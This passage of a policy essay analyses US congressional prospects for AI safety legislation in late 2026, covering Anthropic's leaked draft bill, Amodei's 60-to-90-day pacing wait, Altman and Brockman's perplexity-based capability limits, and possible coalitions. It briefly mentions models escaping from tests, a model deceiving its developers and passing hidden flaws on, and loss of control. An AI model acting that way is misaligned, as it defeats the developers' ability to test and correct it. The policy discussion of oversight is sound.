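A committee might not lead to a law, though. Schumer formed a bipartisan working group on AI that in 2024 recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported little follow-up. A committee can also become too favorable to the industry it oversees. In 1946 Congress created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and, unusually, let it write bills for both chambers. Critics later accused it of promoting the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

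Existing committees can start work sooner. From 3 January Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas, which are orders to testify or hand over documents. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects what lawmakers say they will investigate. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become Speaker, has promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging" inquiry into Nvidia and the Commerce Department. Hearings could reveal what happens inside the labs, including how often their models escape from tests. This evidence might persuade the Republicans whose votes a bill needs.

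### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic has proposed two versions of an AI law, and the one it circulated privately was weaker than the one its chief executive published.

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), in The Next Web, safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required firms that evaluate models to have a license. If AI companies choose and pay their own evaluators, an unlicensed evaluator has a good reason to be lenient, much as credit rating agencies were with the banks that paid them before the 2008 financial crisis.

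Under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the proposal in the Senate talks, the government would block the model and the company would have to challenge the decision in court. The order matters because court cases are slow and companies release models quickly. The draft's "imminent" requirement also matters, because a model that could help someone build a biological weapon next year might not pose an imminent risk today. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

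Six weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted Congress to require risk assessments and independent audits, and to let the government block a model's training as well as its release. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. He still opposed a general pause.

He also wanted evaluators to work inside the labs, as government examiners already do at the largest American banks. Unlike pre-release review, this arrangement could catch a problem while a model is still inside the company. An evaluator working at OpenAI might have noticed the break-in at Hugging Face sooner than the company did.

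Amodei's most original proposal is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab can use a much stronger model to develop the next one. A new model that has a hidden flaw, or that deceives its developers, could pass the problem on to the model it helps build. The wait gives people time to look for such problems first. A lab that finishes a new model every six months would lose between a third and a half of the time in which its newest model could help with research. It could still use the previous model, so progress would slow by less than that.

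David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that big labs can absorb, especially when each sells a single family of models. A company that adapts dozens of small models for its customers would have to pay those costs for each one.

This is a good objection to a law that covers every model, but Congress could exempt small developers, as California did. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about small models too, because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Congress therefore has to choose between leaving some dangerous models unregulated and regulating many harmless ones. Sacks's objection applies less easily to the 60-to-90-day wait, which would burden the leading labs most.

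### Altman and Brockman's limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman warned that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI, one that wants what its developers want, if it were "vastly beyond our understanding".

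Under Altman and Brockman's plan, unlike Sanders's ban, a company could earn permission to go further, which is the approach Gary Marcus preferred.

Any such limit needs a measure of ability. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), in The Next Web, the two men suggested perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. For each word in a passage, the model gives a probability to the word that actually comes next. If it gives probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ to *n* words, its perplexity is

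(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, so the perplexity is the square root of 16, which is 4. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and it changes smoothly as models improve, so regulators could see a limit approaching. But language models passed people at guessing the next word years ago, when they were still much worse at most other things. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which gave the company's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

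Kaplan also objected that the limit would push labs toward more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking or programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab at the limit could therefore keep building more dangerous models without breaking the rule.

The proposal is an invitation to other labs, not yet a bill. Congress may still have to act, because the agreement could break antitrust law. A short law allowing the labs to make the agreement under government supervision would be much easier to write than one creating a new regulator, but voting for it would require many members of Congress to trust the companies they trust least.

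### Do the labs want rules that help them?

Lawmakers in both parties have lost patience with AI executives. Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack the week before Amodei's first essay on pacing, and he and Richard Blumenthal later pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their testing bill, according to Solender. Van Hollen wrote that the American people should decide how companies develop AI, "not a small handful of tech leaders". Some lawmakers are also impatient with Congress. When asked about AI, Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other things Congress had failed to do, starting with election security.

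Skeptics can point to a specific difference between Anthropic's private draft and Amodei's published outline. Amodei publicly called for the government to have the power to stop a company from training a model, but Anthropic's draft bill would have made it hard to stop a model from being released. The company may have changed its mind after the backlash, or it may have written the draft to suit Republicans who would never vote for stronger regulation. Its lobbying in 2027 will show which version it wants.

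Other evidence counts against the charge that the labs only want protection. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. Amodei confirmed some of this, writing that Anthropic had postponed releases and delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks.

A bill's text matters more than the labs' motives. For each clause, Congress can ask whether it burdens a leading lab more than its smaller rivals and whether someone outside the industry can enforce it. The wait and the power to block training that Amodei proposes do well on both questions, but a rule that let companies choose unlicensed evaluators would be weak on enforcement.

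### Four possible coalitions

People who fear catastrophe and people who resent the power of AI companies have already worked together. On 16 September, the day after Sanders and Steve Bannon spoke at the same conference, a group of organizations sent the Senate a letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, the progressive group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted the government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to check models, and states to remain free to go further.

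This coalition is large, but data centers could split it. The letter doesn't mention data centers or jobs, which probably helped the signatories agree. A group that fears loss of control could accept more data centers in exchange for strict testing, but a populist senator who made that trade would have little to show voters who are angry about their electric bills. The bills this coalition favors are the ones Trump is most likely to veto, so the coalition may need the full 11 senators and 28 to 30 representatives.

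The leading labs could instead join moderates of both parties behind something like the Senate's bill. It could pass with 40 Democratic senators and 20 Republicans, even if 16 Democrats refused to give up state laws. This coalition is most likely to split over the government's power to block a model. If the government has to prove its case in court first, many Democrats will say that the companies are still policing themselves. If it can block a model without going to court, Republicans may call that the licensing system Trump ruled out in June. OpenAI and Anthropic have already disagreed about the Senate talks, so the labs may not lobby together.

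The industry and the White House both want preemption, but it will be harder to get than in 2025. Even if every Republican supported it, they would need 16 Democrats in the Senate and between 43 and 45 in the House, and Democratic leaders could refuse to hold a vote. The only way to win that many Democrats is to offer them real federal rules. Such an offer would divide the coalition, because Amodei and Altman now want binding limits, while Sacks and many investors want as few as possible.

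Progressives and libertarians could work together on surveillance. Axios reported that Greg Casar wants to close loopholes that let data brokers, companies that buy and sell personal information, gather data on Americans. Government agencies can buy some of this data without a warrant. AI makes this more worrying because it can search millions of people's records for patterns that no team of detectives would have time to find. In April 2024 the House voted 219 to 199, with support from both parties, to stop police and intelligence agencies from buying such data, but the Senate never took up the bill. Republican state legislators in Pennsylvania and West Virginia have also joined Democrats on AI surveillance.

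Even Sacks might sympathize, since he fears a government that uses AI to watch everyone. But the alliance would not extend beyond this subject. Casar also wants a new federal department that decides who may build advanced AI, and a libertarian would see that as another way for the state to control people. And a surveillance law would do nothing about a model that escapes its developers' control.

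A law on AI that builds better AI may be a more useful compromise. Casar wants to ban this kind of AI. Hickenlooper, who is much closer to the center of the party, asked his leaders to consider a ban in a letter in which he also praised AI's potential in medicine. Amodei would allow it after a wait. Their proposals are very different, but all three are worried about the same step in AI development, and a law that required a wait and an outside inspection would give each of them part of what he wants.

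### How the labels affect the votes

The word "doomer" makes it politically riskier for a Republican to vote for a safety law. After Trump called the danger a hoax, a senator who talked about extinction would seem to be siding with the president's enemies. Thune avoided the problem by promising guardrails that would not harm America's "ability to stay ahead in the AI race". Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats. A Republican can support tests for those reasons without accepting anything Sacks has mocked. But a bill written to avoid the label may also leave out loss of control, the danger that Amodei and Sanders worry about most.

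The label "accelerationist" does less damage, because few voters know the word. Democrats are more likely to attack "Big Tech" or "oligarchs", and those names create a similar problem for them. Klobuchar needs Republican votes to get a bill past the filibuster, and Republicans may want the labs' approval. A progressive who has spent a year attacking the companies would find it hard to vote for a bill that OpenAI supports, even a good one.

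Democrats may also be tempted to make the division more partisan. Hickenlooper wants a select committee partly to position Democrats as "the party Americans trust". That might help them win the presidential election in 2028, but Republicans have little reason to join a committee meant partly to help the other party. Democrats need four Republicans, and would find them more easily if the committee were bipartisan, as Luján and Van Hollen proposed.

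Labels might matter much less after an accident. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner told reporters in September. ABC News gave two examples of Congress and a president working quickly across party lines once a crisis was already doing damage. George W. Bush agreed with congressional Democrats on a bank rescue in 2008, and Trump's officials worked with Democrats to support the economy during the pandemic in 2020.
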